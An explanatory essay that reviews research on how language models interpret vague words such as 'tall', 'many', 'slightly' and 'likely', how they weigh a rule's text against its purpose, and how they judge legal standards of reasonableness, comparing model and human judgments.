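A listener who doesn't know the speaker's threshold can learn something about it from the speaker's choice of words. Kennedy describes a theory by Lassiter and Goodman in which the listener assumes that speakers try to be informative. In a simple version, the speaker either calls a man tall or says nothing. Let $p$ be the share of men above the threshold. The smaller $p$ is, the more the word "tall" narrows down the man's height, so we can write its value to the speaker as

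$$U = \ln(1/p) - C,$$

where $C$ is the effort of saying it. If a man is above the threshold, the speaker calls him tall with probability $e^{\alpha U}/(1+e^{\alpha U})$, where $\alpha$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the better option.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 4, $C$ is 2 and the listener initially treats thresholds of 170, 182 and 191 cm as equally likely. If men's heights are normally distributed with the average and spread given above, about 76%, 16% and 1% of men exceed these thresholds, respectively.

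- With a threshold of 170 cm, "tall" is so uninformative that the speaker would use it for only about one in 1,000 of the men who qualify.
- With a threshold of 182 cm, the speaker would use it for about 35% of them.
- With a threshold of 191 cm, the speaker would use it for nearly all of them, but very few men qualify.

For each threshold, the listener multiplies the share of men who qualify by the chance that the speaker would use the word. The results are about 0.0008, 0.055 and 0.011. Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 1% for 170 cm, 82% for 182 cm and 17% for 191 cm. The figures depend on the values we chose for $\alpha$ and $C$, but the example shows how "tall" can come to mean "well above average" without anyone stating a threshold.

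### From "strong" to "early winter"

*Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners* (Lipkin, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model could estimate thresholds without doing this calculation explicitly. The model was Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing computer code. The prompt described a game of tug-of-war in which players' strength averages 50, with a standard deviation of 20. The researchers then gave Codex a sentence such as "Jack is strong" and compared the probabilities of 11 translations into code, which set the threshold at values from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Sixty people, split between two experiments, provided the human baseline by setting thresholds with a slider.

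When a description set a lower limit on Jack's strength, the model's thresholds resembled the human ones for every phrase without a negation, such as "strong" and "pretty strong", but for only half of the phrases with one, such as "not weak". The model did worse when the code had to set an upper limit, as "weak" and "not strong" require. In those cases, its thresholds resembled the human ones only for a control sentence about "at most average strength". Its thresholds for weakness were too high, so it would have counted some players as weak when the participants did not.

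The second experiment put players in beginner, intermediate and professional leagues, with average strengths of 30, 50 and 70. The model matched people on 17 of 18 sentences, including those that described a league indirectly, such as "very strong for a novice". Three features of the method make this result less impressive. The prompt supplied the averages, so the model only had to pick the right league, not know how strong its players usually are. A match meant only that the model's and people's thresholds were significantly more alike than shuffled versions of them. The researchers had also adjusted the spread of the model's answers for each sentence to fit human answers to the other sentences.

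The closest successor with newer models is *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), which uses a party game. A player sees two opposites and a clue, and guesses where the clue belongs on a scale from 0 to 100. On the scale from hot (0) to cold (100), forty people placed "early winter" at 76 on average. The study used 100 clues on 50 scales and tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The best model in each family typically had a correlation above 0.9 with the average human guess. The strongest models came about as close as people did to the number the clue-giver had in mind, so they got roughly the right positions as well as the right order.

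But the models' guesses were too concentrated, so they understated how much people disagree. The researchers also picked the clue that worked best for human guessers in each case, which probably made the task easier than judging an arbitrary borderline case. They did not repeat the earlier test of "not strong", so the result doesn't show whether newer models still have trouble with negation.

The order of words on a scale also doesn't determine what each word rules out. Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*, found that models of the time, including GPT-4, had a lot of information about which adjectives share a scale and which are stronger, but were poor at predicting when people take a weaker word to exclude a stronger one. For example, people tend to take "likely" to mean "not certain", but they don't tend to take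 "good" to mean "not excellent". Someone who took "good" to exclude "excellent" might deny excellent work a bonus that a rule promises for good work.

### "Many", "some" and "most"

The thresholds for vague quantifiers such as "many" also shift with context. *VAQUUM* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2025) collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people, who judged how accurately statements such as "There are many apples in the image" described 1,089 photographs, each showing between 2 and 100 objects. As the number of objects rose, people rated "many" and "a lot of" higher and "few" and "a few" lower.

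The researchers tested five small models that accept images, and the results depended on how they measured the verdict. When they used the probability that a model would produce each statement, LLaVA-OneVision was the most human-like model, and its correlation with the human ratings ranged from 0.22 for "some" to 0.54 for "a lot of". InstructBLIP and Molmo did not distinguish between the quantifiers. When the researchers asked for a score from 0 to 100, the three models that could answer mostly gave scores near 0 or 100. They also accepted "some" however many objects the picture showed, perhaps because they read it as "at least one".

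The correlations probably understate how well the best models agree with people, because each combination of picture and statement had only about three human ratings, which makes the human averages noisy. The disagreement between methods is harder to dismiss. LLaVA-OneVision's probabilities changed with the number of objects in a way fairly similar to people's judgments, but few of its scores fell in the middle of the scale.

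A model might misuse "many" just because it can't count. To separate word choice from counting, Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, showed 240 people and five models pictures of 100 black squares and white circles. Each chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares and estimated their proportion. The study covered six languages, with 40 people for each.

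People generally used the four words in that order as the proportion rose, although Catalan speakers used the equivalents of "a few" and "some" for the same range. Of the two models that reason before answering, o4-mini kept the human order, while GLM-4.6V rarely chose "many" and used it only where it also used "some". The models differed more from people in how the words were spaced. People used "most" most often for proportions of 91% to 100%, whereas the two models used it most often somewhere between 51% and 70%. Both models estimated proportions well, so miscounting is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Their use of "most" is also logically correct, since 60% of the squares is most of them, but a person who heard the word would probably picture a larger share than the model was describing.

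### Turning "slightly" into a number

An assistant that controls a budget or a thermostat has to turn "slightly" into an amount. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested this in 6,620 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In the simplest version, the instruction was "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation", and the model set the percentage of their time to spend on it. Tabach also replaced "slightly" with each of nine other words, up to "drastically".

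At a temperature of zero, the model gave only five different median answers for the ten words. It gave 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", and 70% for the strongest words. Its answers roughly followed Tabach's ordering of the words, with a rank correlation of 0.845, where 1 would be a perfect match. The one odd exception was "moderately", which got 45%, less than "slightly".

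Tabach didn't compare the model with people, who may not distinguish "slightly" from "marginally" either. Tabach also didn't test the instruction without an intensity word, so 50% may just be the model's usual response to a request for more time.

The starting share often affected the model's answer more than the word did. When the prompt said that innovation currently took 0% or 5% of the time, the model chose new shares about 40 percentage points higher for strong words than for weak ones. When the starting share was 50%, the gap was 5 points. At 75%, the model chose 80% for all ten words. Some narrowing is reasonable because a higher starting share leaves less room for an increase, but at 75% the model could still have raised the share by up to 25 points for "drastic" instead of 5.

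At 89% the model's behaviour changed abruptly, in a way that could not have been predicted from how it treats these words at low settings. Weak words still led to small increases, but with "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" the model made no change in any of 30 trials. It made no change in 29 trials with "dramatically", but in only two with "drastically", which means almost the same thing. In the other "drastically" trials, it typically raised the share to about 91%.

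### Words for probability

Researchers have much better human data on words such as "unlikely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* asked 19 models, from Llama3-8B to GPT-5.5, to give each of 11 expressions a number from 0 to 100, and repeated each question ten times. The human baseline came from a 1990 review by Mosteller and Youtz, which combined 20 studies. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did and closely matched people's numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other expressions higher numbers than people did.

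The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. The gap comes partly from averaging, because some people read the word as close to 0 and others as close to 50. Few people's readings were near 37, and the models' average is close to the second group's reading.

Pairs of opposites show the shift more clearly. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact complements, their numbers would add up to 100. The table gives the actual totals.

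| Pair | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| Improbable and probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| Unlikely and likely | 95.7 | 85 |

The models' numbers for opposite probability words come closer to adding up to 100% than people's do, so the models' usage is arguably more logical than human usage here. But it can still mislead a patient, who may read that side effects are "unlikely" and assume a lower risk than the number the model gives that word.

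The smallest models did not use the words consistently. When the researchers asked each model to turn a number into a word and then turn the word back into a number, GPT-5.5 missed the original by 4.5 points on average. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B missed by more than 27 points on average, while answering "50" every time would have missed by 25.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied how models use such words about their own answers. They compiled the average values people assign to 115 expressions and checked whether those values predicted which of a model's answers were correct. The values predicted this better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers concluded that models attach different numbers to the words than people do, and that "possible"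 often expresses less doubt when a model uses it than when a person does. This fits the higher number for "possible" in the other study. But the method can't fully separate meaning from overconfidence, because a model could use "likely" exactly as people do and still be wrong too often.

*Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why models match order better than spacing. It found that models could rank political parties on an issue even when they could not place each party on a scale, and it suggests that models learn the order because that is what their training text contains. People often write that one party is to the left of another without giving either a number. The explanation fits "slightly" better than it fits "likely", since some organisations publish scales that assign numbers to probability words.

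### Rules that say "reasonable" or "slightly"

A model can rank cases correctly and still misapply a rule, because a rule usually needs a threshold. Suppose a company pays for "reasonable" hotels, and its staff would draw the line at £150 a night while a model draws it at £180. Both would rank every hotel in the same order and agree about a £60 room and a £900 suite, but they would disagree about every claim between £150 and £180. If most claims fall in that range, the model will get most of them wrong by the company's standards.

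None of these experiments tested "reasonable", which is harder than "tall" because it combines several scales. A hotel might be cheap but far away, or expensive but the only one with a free room. Kennedy discusses the linguist Timothy Grinsell's proposal that such words, including "healthy", can produce circular rankings, in which A is healthier than B, B is healthier than C and C is healthier than A. If Grinsell is right, there may be no single ranking of reasonable hotels for a model to learn, and we can infer little about "reasonable" from good results with "strong" or "likely".

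The simplest way to make "slightly" precise is to state the amount. When Tabach asked for specific percentages, the model reproduced them exactly. But people often choose a vague word because they can't foresee every situation, and a fixed number would remove that flexibility. They can still name the comparison class, which Codex could use in Lipkin and colleagues' tug-of-war game when the prompt gave the average for each league. A policy might therefore allow hotels that are "reasonable for that city" and include the city's average price.

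## Applying a rule when its wording and its purpose disagree

A fixed limit of £150 a night would remove the vagueness from the company's hotel policy, but some claims would still be hard to decide. Suppose the last room near a meeting costs £155, while a hotel across town costs £140 plus a £40 taxi. Booking the nearer room would break the policy's literal text but serve its purpose, which was to save money.

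Hart and Lon Fuller argued about such conflicts in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Hart held that the text settles core cases by itself, so an attendant can turn a car away from the park without asking why the council banned vehicles. Fuller replied with the example of a working truck from the Second World War that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it would endanger nobody there, and Fuller thought the rule did not forbid it. If Fuller was right, even the car is forbidden only because of the rule's purpose, and we overlook this because the text gives the same result for cars.

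This is partly a dispute about the nature of law, since Hart believed people can identify the law without making moral judgments and Fuller did not. But it also involves a claim about how people apply rules, which experimenters can test.

### How people weigh text and purpose

The test needs cases in which a rule's text and purpose disagree. For example, an apartment owner might ban shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor could then violate the rule's text, its purpose, both, or neither.

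| | Floor stays clean | Floor gets dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor wears shoes | Brand-new shoes | Dirty boots |
| Visitor wears no shoes | Clean bare feet | Dirty bare feet |

Hart and Fuller would agree about the dirty boots and the clean feet. The new shoes are a text-only case, because they break the text without defeating the purpose, and the dirty feet are a purpose-only case. Someone who goes strictly by the text will say that the new shoes break the rule and the dirty feet don't, while someone who goes strictly by the purpose will say the opposite.

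Struchiner and colleagues ran experiments of this kind in 2020, in Portuguese and mostly with Brazilian volunteers. In one, 200 people judged rules about shoes, vehicles, phones and sleeping at a station. The estimated probability of their saying that a case broke the rule was 62% when it violated only the rule's wording and 22% when it violated only the rule's purpose. Wording therefore counted for more than purpose, but people who went strictly by the wording would have produced 100% and 0%.

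The greater influence of a rule's text over its purpose depended on what else the researchers asked. In another experiment, 364 people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that someone had broken a rule. When they did not also judge whether the person was to blame, the average rating was 3.46 for cases that broke only the rule's text and 3.54 for cases that broke only its purpose. When they did judge blame, the averages were 4.58 and 3.45.

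Struchiner and colleagues offer two explanations. The ordinary concept of a rule may include both text and purpose, in varying weights. Alternatively, the concept may be purely textual, and people may say that someone broke the rule when they have no other way to express blame. If the second explanation is right, the verdicts that follow purpose are mistakes, which matters when human answers are used as the standard for a model.

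In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023) reported six more experiments with 2,473 people. The first, with 127 law students in Ireland, gave rules either a good or a bad purpose. For example, a family forbids touching anyone outside the home, either to avoid a dangerous virus or to protect its "racial purity". The students' ratings of whether an act violated the rule rose by about two points out of seven when the act defeated a good purpose, but by only 0.35, which was not statistically significant, when it defeated a bad one. The students were evidently not just working out what the rule's author wanted.

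The same researchers tested the effect of time on 359 people. One group had to answer within four seconds and the other had to wait at least 15. In the hurried group, 52% said that text-only cases broke the rule, compared with 67% in the delayed group. For purpose-only cases, the shares were 43% and 26%. Answers to the clear cases hardly differed between the groups. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that people's first reaction is moral and that reflection brings them closer to the text. However, time may not be the only cause, because the delayed group also saw the story again and had to explain each answer in writing, and a rule's wording is easy to cite in an explanation.

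People's preference for text can also reverse. For example, a headmaster might ban phones in class either to make students pay attention or to reduce envy of expensive accessories. In an experiment with 404 people, when the purpose was hard to guess from the rule, text-only cases averaged about 3.3 on a four-point scale and purpose-only cases about 2.6. When the purpose was easy to guess, the averages were about 2.6 and 2.8. It made no difference whether the person in the story knew the purpose. There is therefore no single human balance between text and purpose for a model to match.

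### Thirteen models and five experiments

Early comparisons of models with people used published materials. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight human studies with four models. Even models whose answers correlated highly with people's tended to exaggerate the human effects. But the stories were already online, so the models could have learned the usual answers without learning how to apply a rule.

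Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tried to distinguish competence from memorization in five experiments with 13 models. For the first, they wrote new versions of published stories about four rules, which banned dogs from a restaurant, vehicles from a park, shoes from a home and the shooting of wild animals. For example, they replaced a blind man who brings a guide dog into the restaurant with a man with a disability who brings a service dog. In a case that violates the rule's purpose but not its wording, they replaced a naughty monkey with a squawking parrot.

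The researchers finished collecting answers in January 2025, and the latest training cutoff among the models was May 2024. They recruited 120 people, excluded five for incomplete answers or a failed attention check, and ran GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B 240 times each. Each person or model run judged all 16 cases, four for each rule, from either the old set or the new one, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person in the story broke the rule. The researchers set each model's temperature to match the spread of people's answers as closely as possible, but the models' answers still varied less.

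Both text and purpose influenced people and all four models, in both the old and the new stories. Breaking the text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old stories but by only 2.78 in the new ones, although Nunes and colleagues had predicted no difference. The effect of text on the models also fell, from about 3.1–4.2 points in the old stories, depending on the model, to 2.6–3.5 in the new ones, while the effect of purpose rose from 1.7–2.6 points to 2.4–3.2.

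Nunes and colleagues see this shared shift as a sign that the models picked up a subtle difference between the sets that the stories' writers had missed. The evidence from humans is weak, because the change was only 0.3 points and barely statistically significant (p = 0.036). But the finding that the models are sensitive to text and purpose in the new stories does not depend on that evidence.

The second experiment used newer and cheaper models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the question, and sometimes reversed the scale so that 1 meant "strongly agree". A model that favored high numbers regardless of their meaning would have changed its verdicts on the reversed scale. Text and purpose still affected the verdicts with all four system prompts and on both scales, although the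 size of their effects varied.

Nunes and colleagues then averaged the ratings for each case and correlated them with the human averages, for each model with every combination of system prompt, scale and set of stories. The median correlation was about 0.91 and the lowest, from GPT-5 Mini, was 0.775. By then the new stories were online and some of these models could have seen them, but GPT-5 Mini's training data stopped in May 2024. All four models matched people better on the new stories than on the old ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the match came from memorising the old stories.

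### Described time pressure and actual reasoning

In the third and fourth experiments, the prompts included the time limits that people had faced. Each story was followed by a reminder that the model either had only four seconds to answer or had to reflect for 15 seconds. Neither reminder changed how long the model had to compute, because a valid answer was a single token. Nunes and colleagues therefore argue that a competent model should ignore the reminders, while one that had memorised the human results might reproduce the shift towards text.

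GPT-4o and Llama ignored them, but the other two older models reacted. The table shows how often those two models said that the person broke the rule in the conflict cases, alongside the percentage of Flanagan and colleagues' participants who said so.

| | Text-only, hurried | Text-only, delayed | Purpose-only, hurried | Purpose-only, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 67 | 43 | 26 |
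| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54 | 70 | 46 | 49 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 89 | 98 | 18 | 24 |

Gemini's answers to text-only cases were very close to people's in both conditions. After the imaginary delay, people's answers to purpose-only cases fell, but Gemini's did not, and Claude's rose slightly. Simply copying the human results would not produce either model's pattern.

The reminders affected all four newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 gave purpose more weight after the described delay. Many of these effects disappeared when the researchers looked at a single system prompt or scale, but the effects of text and purpose never did.

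It is unclear what a competent model should do here. Some of the system prompts told the newer models to act as participants in a study, and a model playing a participant with four seconds to answer might reasonably imitate a hurried person. Nunes and colleagues acknowledge that a model has to choose between predicting what that person would say and answering as a system with no time limit. The reminders may therefore have tested how models play a role more than how they apply a rule.

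The last experiment varied the models' reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B judged cases at low, medium and high settings, with 60 runs at each setting. Three of the five showed no significant change. GPT-OSS found more violations at low effort than at higher settings. For Claude Sonnet 5, breaking the rule's text raised the chance of a "yes" by 79 percentage points at low effort and 69 at high effort. More reasoning therefore weakened the text's influence on Sonnet's verdicts, whereas the forced delay had strengthened it in people.

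Nunes and colleagues interpret the mostly stable verdicts as a sign that models apply rules fluently, without having to work out each answer. But memorised answers would also produce stable verdicts, and this experiment used the published stories. With only 60 runs per setting, it could also have missed small changes. The few reasoning passages the researchers could read tended to discuss the text, even in purpose-only cases, and seldom mentioned the purpose, so reading them would reveal little about the role of purpose.

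### From matching answers to conceptual competence

Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models have some genuine competence with the concept of a rule. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. A model that had only memorised published answers would not match people on cases written after its training cutoff.
2. The models did match people on such cases.
3. Someone who is competent with the concept of a rule responds to differences that matter to whether a person broke it, and ignores differences that don't.
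4. The models responded to text and purpose, and kept doing so when system prompts and scales changed.
5. The models therefore have a general competence in applying rules.

The new stories rule out word-for-word memory, but a model could still be relying on a slightly more general pattern, because swapping a guide dog for a service dog leaves the story's structure intact. The model could have learned from many discussions that bans on dogs have an exception for assistance dogs, and applied that exception without weighing the rule's purpose. Whether this counts as memory or competence depends partly on how we define those terms, but the learned exception would not help the model with a rule that nobody had discussed.

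This worry is more serious because all four rules are short prohibitions with decent and fairly obvious purposes, and the ban on vehicles in the park may be the most discussed hypothetical rule in legal philosophy. Flanagan and colleagues' phone ban suggests a harder test, because a model that has learned only that schools ban phones to stop distraction should misjudge a ban meant to reduce envy. The experiments on models did not vary how easy the purpose was to guess, or whether it was good or bad.

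There is also evidence that models can miss small changes of meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded moral scenarios on which models had agreed well with people. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two campaigns equally moral. The paper concludes that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. It tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a model of human behaviour, so the result may not hold for current systems. The models that Nunes and colleagues tested did distinguish an unruly dog from a well-trained one, but those stories differ by more than one word.

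The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because half the cases are clear ones, such as dirty boots and clean bare feet, on which almost any method of applying the rule will agree with people. A program that ignored purpose and answered "yes" exactly when someone broke the text would have "yes" rates of 0, 0, 100 and 100% for clean feet, dirty feet, new shoes and dirty boots. Averaged over all their rules, the rates for Flanagan and colleagues' delayed group were 6, 26, 67 and 96%. The program's rates correlate with these at 0.93, although it disagrees with a third of the people who judged the text-only cases. With the hurried group, the correlation would still be 0.78.

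These figures aren't directly comparable with the study's own correlations, which used ratings of individual stories. But they show why we need to look at the effect of purpose separately. Let $B$, $T$, $P$ and $N$ be the average ratings when someone violates both text and purpose, the text only, the purpose only and neither. The two effects are

$$E_{\text{text}} = \frac{(B+T)-(P+N)}{2}, \qquad E_{\text{purpose}} = \frac{(B+P)-(T+N)}{2}.$$

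$E_{\text{purpose}}$ is zero for the program that ignores purpose, but it was at least 1.7 points for the four models in the first experiment, so the models did more than check the wording. This is much better evidence that they are sensitive to purpose than a correlation of 0.91.

Subtracting one effect from the other leaves

$$E_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{purpose}} = T - P,$$

which is the gap between the two kinds of conflict case. In the old stories, even the smallest effect of text (3.08) exceeded the largest effect of purpose (2.56). Every model must therefore have rated text-only cases at least half a point higher than purpose-only cases. In the new stories the two ranges overlap, so some models may have treated the two kinds of conflict almost equally.

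Models also disagree with people most in the conflict cases. After the imaginary delay, Claude 3 Opus said that 98% of text-only cases broke the rule, while people who had really waited said 67% did. An organisation that used the model to enforce a ban on shoes would get the expected answer about dirty boots, but many visitors in new shoes would find the model too strict.

This disagreement doesn't by itself count against the model's competence. Nunes and colleagues say that agreement with people is neither necessary nor sufficient for competence, and if the concept of a rule is purely textual, Claude's 98% was more accurate than people's 67%. But in that case, the models' sensitivity to purpose would also be an error, one they had learned from people. To test this, researchers would need to ask models about blame as well as violation, as Struchiner and colleagues did with people. If a model's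 verdicts on the rule became more textual once it could assign blame separately, the model would at least show the human pattern that both explanations try to account for.

In the experiments, which covered four familiar rules, the models used both the text of each rule and its purpose in cases they had not seen before, when the prompt stated a decent purpose next to the text. How much weight they gave to each depended on the model. These results are too narrow to show a general competence.

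### When the exception is only implied

Nunes and colleagues' stories state the rule's purpose outright, but in real cases readers often have to work out why an exception might apply. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models judge Korean customer-support conversations against written rules. In 36 cases, the client mentioned the circumstances for an exception only indirectly, so a literal reading of the rule led to a different verdict from the intended one. The share of verdicts matching the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92%. It was about 90% for GPT-5.4 nano and about half for two Gemini models.

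These differences were mostly not random. When the researchers repeated the same request three times, five of the six models had an agreement score of at least 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. A company could therefore change how strictly it enforces its rules just by switching models. The figures alone do not show whether the literal models failed to detect the hint or detected it and treated it as irrelevant.

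Models can also read some rules more broadly than others. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared models' default judgments with the ones they gave when told to read a rule broadly or narrowly. Most leaned towards broad readings, but for a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions, most leaned towards narrow ones. A broad reading isn't necessarily based on a rule's purpose, since a literal reading of "vehicle" can cover more than the purpose requires. Still, the result is another reason not to infer a general habit of interpretation from four rules.

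Some legal experiments seem to contradict the finding that models consider more than the text. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The human judges had given sympathy some weight, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. In the same article, Posner describes the AI as "a formalist".

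*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* found the same rigidity on a larger scale. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and tended to ignore the law when told to decide by justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference.

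The results are compatible if models treat a rule's purpose differently from other moral considerations. A restaurant's wish to avoid noisy pets helps explain what its ban on dogs means, but a defendant's likeable character is irrelevant to what a war crimes statute means. People separate the two less sharply. In one of Flanagan and colleagues' experiments, participants rated text-only violations 4.74 out of 7 when the person was blameworthy for a reason unrelated to the rule, and 4.06 otherwise.

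The instructions may also explain some of the difference. Instructing a model to follow the law tells it which side to take in a conflict, but asking it whether someone broke a rule does not. A fair comparison would ask the same model the same question about both kinds of case, varying the rule's purpose in one and the person's likeability in the other.

### Standards such as "reasonable"

Lawyers distinguish a rule, which states in advance what counts as compliance, from a standard, which leaves that to the judgment of whoever applies it. A speed limit of 45 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A standard has much less text that could conflict with its purpose, and the person applying it has to decide what that purpose requires in each situation.

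Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models for 25 reasonable quantities, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should last, and put each question to each model 20 times. About half of the 500 human participants estimated what was reasonable, and the rest estimated what was ideal. The questions included no further facts, and the researchers told the models not to reason before answering.

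Patel and colleagues conclude that models generally track human judgments of reasonableness. The distributions of answers nevertheless differed significantly for 23 of the 25 questions. The two exceptions were the delay to a construction project and the number of inappropriate comments before someone should report a colleague. Many of the other differences were moderate, which becomes clearer from the chance that a random model answer $M$ exceeds a random human answer $H$, counting ties as half:

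$$P(M>H) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(M=H).$$

The measure is 0.5 when neither side tends to give higher numbers. It differed significantly from 0.5 for 19 questions, but was above 0.8 or below 0.2 for only four of them. Statistical significance was also easy to reach, because 20 answers from one model are much less informative than answers from 20 people.

Some of the gaps would matter a great deal in court. The table gives the median answers to five of the questions.

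| Quantity | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for an ex-employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues point out that the models' answers here favour governments and companies more than people's answers do. The models' answers were also slightly closer to those of participants who were white, male, older or more educated.

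Another possible explanation is that models recall figures from the law. The models' median for detention was 90 days, which is also the period US immigration law sets for removing people the government has ordered to leave. Most models also gave 24 hours as reasonable notice before a landlord enters a home, which is a common legal minimum in the United States. Patel and colleagues also observe that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Using legal figures may be appropriate here, because the prompt asked for "legally reasonable" quantities in a legal setting, but a model that repeats a legal minimum has not judged what would be reasonable for a particular tenant.

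A number also doesn't show how a model arrived at it. Patel and colleagues cite Kevin Tobia's earlier finding that the quantities people call reasonable tend to fall between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. The new study asked models only for reasonable quantities, not average or ideal ones, so it can't show whether models' answers follow the same pattern.

Changing one feature of a case at a time reveals more. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) did this for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. An economic test called the Hand formula says that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose cost $B$ is lower than the expected harm, so that

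$$B < P \times L,$$

where $P$ is the probability of an accident and $L$ the loss it would cause. Suppose a shop could prevent a one-in-1,000 chance of a £30,000 injury by spending £20 on extra mopping. The expected harm is £30, so a shop that skips the mopping is negligent by this formula, even if no other shop does it.

An earlier study by Jaeger found that changing the social norm (what other shops do) affected ordinary people's judgments of negligence more than changing the economics did. The models in the new study showed the same pattern, although legal textbooks emphasise costs and benefits and treat custom only as evidence of what is reasonable. The models were therefore not just repeating the textbook test. However, Jaeger's study was already published, so the models could have learned its results, and new cases like those that Nunes and colleagues wrote would make the comparison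 more convincing.

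## Whether the verdict survives a change of wording

Suppose one park attendant asks a model "Is a bicycle forbidden here?" and another asks "Is a bicycle allowed here?" If the model answers "no" to both, the first attendant will let cyclists in and the second will turn them away.

A model's verdict is invariant under rephrasing if it stays the same whenever the wording of the question changes and its meaning does not. If $v(c,w)$ is the verdict on case $c$ under wording $w$, invariance requires

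$$v(c,w)=v(c,w')$$

for any two wordings $w$ and $w'$ with the same meaning. We first have to put the verdicts into a common form, such as "forbidden" or "not forbidden", because a "no" to the first attendant matches a "yes" to the second. Phrasing sensitivity is a failure of invariance.

Many changes to a question do more than reword it. "The cyclist points out that bicycles make no noise" adds an argument that might change a good judge's verdict. "I assume bicycles are fine?" adds only a suggestion, which is no reason to change the verdict. "Do you agree that bicycles are forbidden?" is harder to classify, because it has the same content as a plain question but also hints at an answer. Even replacing one vague word with another, such as "large" with "big", might move the threshold slightly. Translation, which is also a form of rewording, makes that problem worse.

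### The case for asking a model about ordinary meaning

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" He was considering an insurance dispute in which a contractor insured for "landscaping" had installed an in-ground trampoline, on which someone was later injured. US courts often give a legal term its ordinary meaning. In a later case he asked the same question about "physically restrained", to help decide whether the phrase covers threatening someone with a gun.

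Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, and *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) both describe Newsom's reasons. Put together, they form an argument like this:

1. Courts should normally give legal terms their ordinary meaning.
2. Language models learn from an enormous range of ordinary writing.
3. A model can therefore predict how ordinary people use a word in a given context.
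4. Judges can consult a model cheaply and publish both the question and the answer.
5. Models are therefore a useful aid to finding ordinary meaning, alongside dictionaries.

The first premise is about law rather than models, and some scholars reject it because they think the principles judges use to find ordinary meaning are flexible enough to support any outcome.

Newsom saw a weakness in the second premise, since training data leave out speech and under-represent people who write little online. When Newsom asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", it described only the sled, although in some regions the word means a knitted cap.

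The third premise is the most disputed, because using a word differs from talking about it. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, give the example of five-year-olds, who can form regular plurals without knowing what a noun is. A model may likewise have learned patterns in how people use "landscaping" without being able to describe them. Its answer to Newsom's question may instead draw on what people have written about the word in dictionaries and online discussions, in which case asking the model adds little to consulting a dictionary.

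*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes the related objection that supporters treat a persuasive answer as proof of a principled process, but that their experiments show a program can write persuasive legal prose without legal reasoning.

But a judge needs an accurate answer more than a particular process. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested that the most useful method would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. A model that could predict such polls would be useful even if it had learned everything from dictionaries. The third premise is therefore partly an empirical question.

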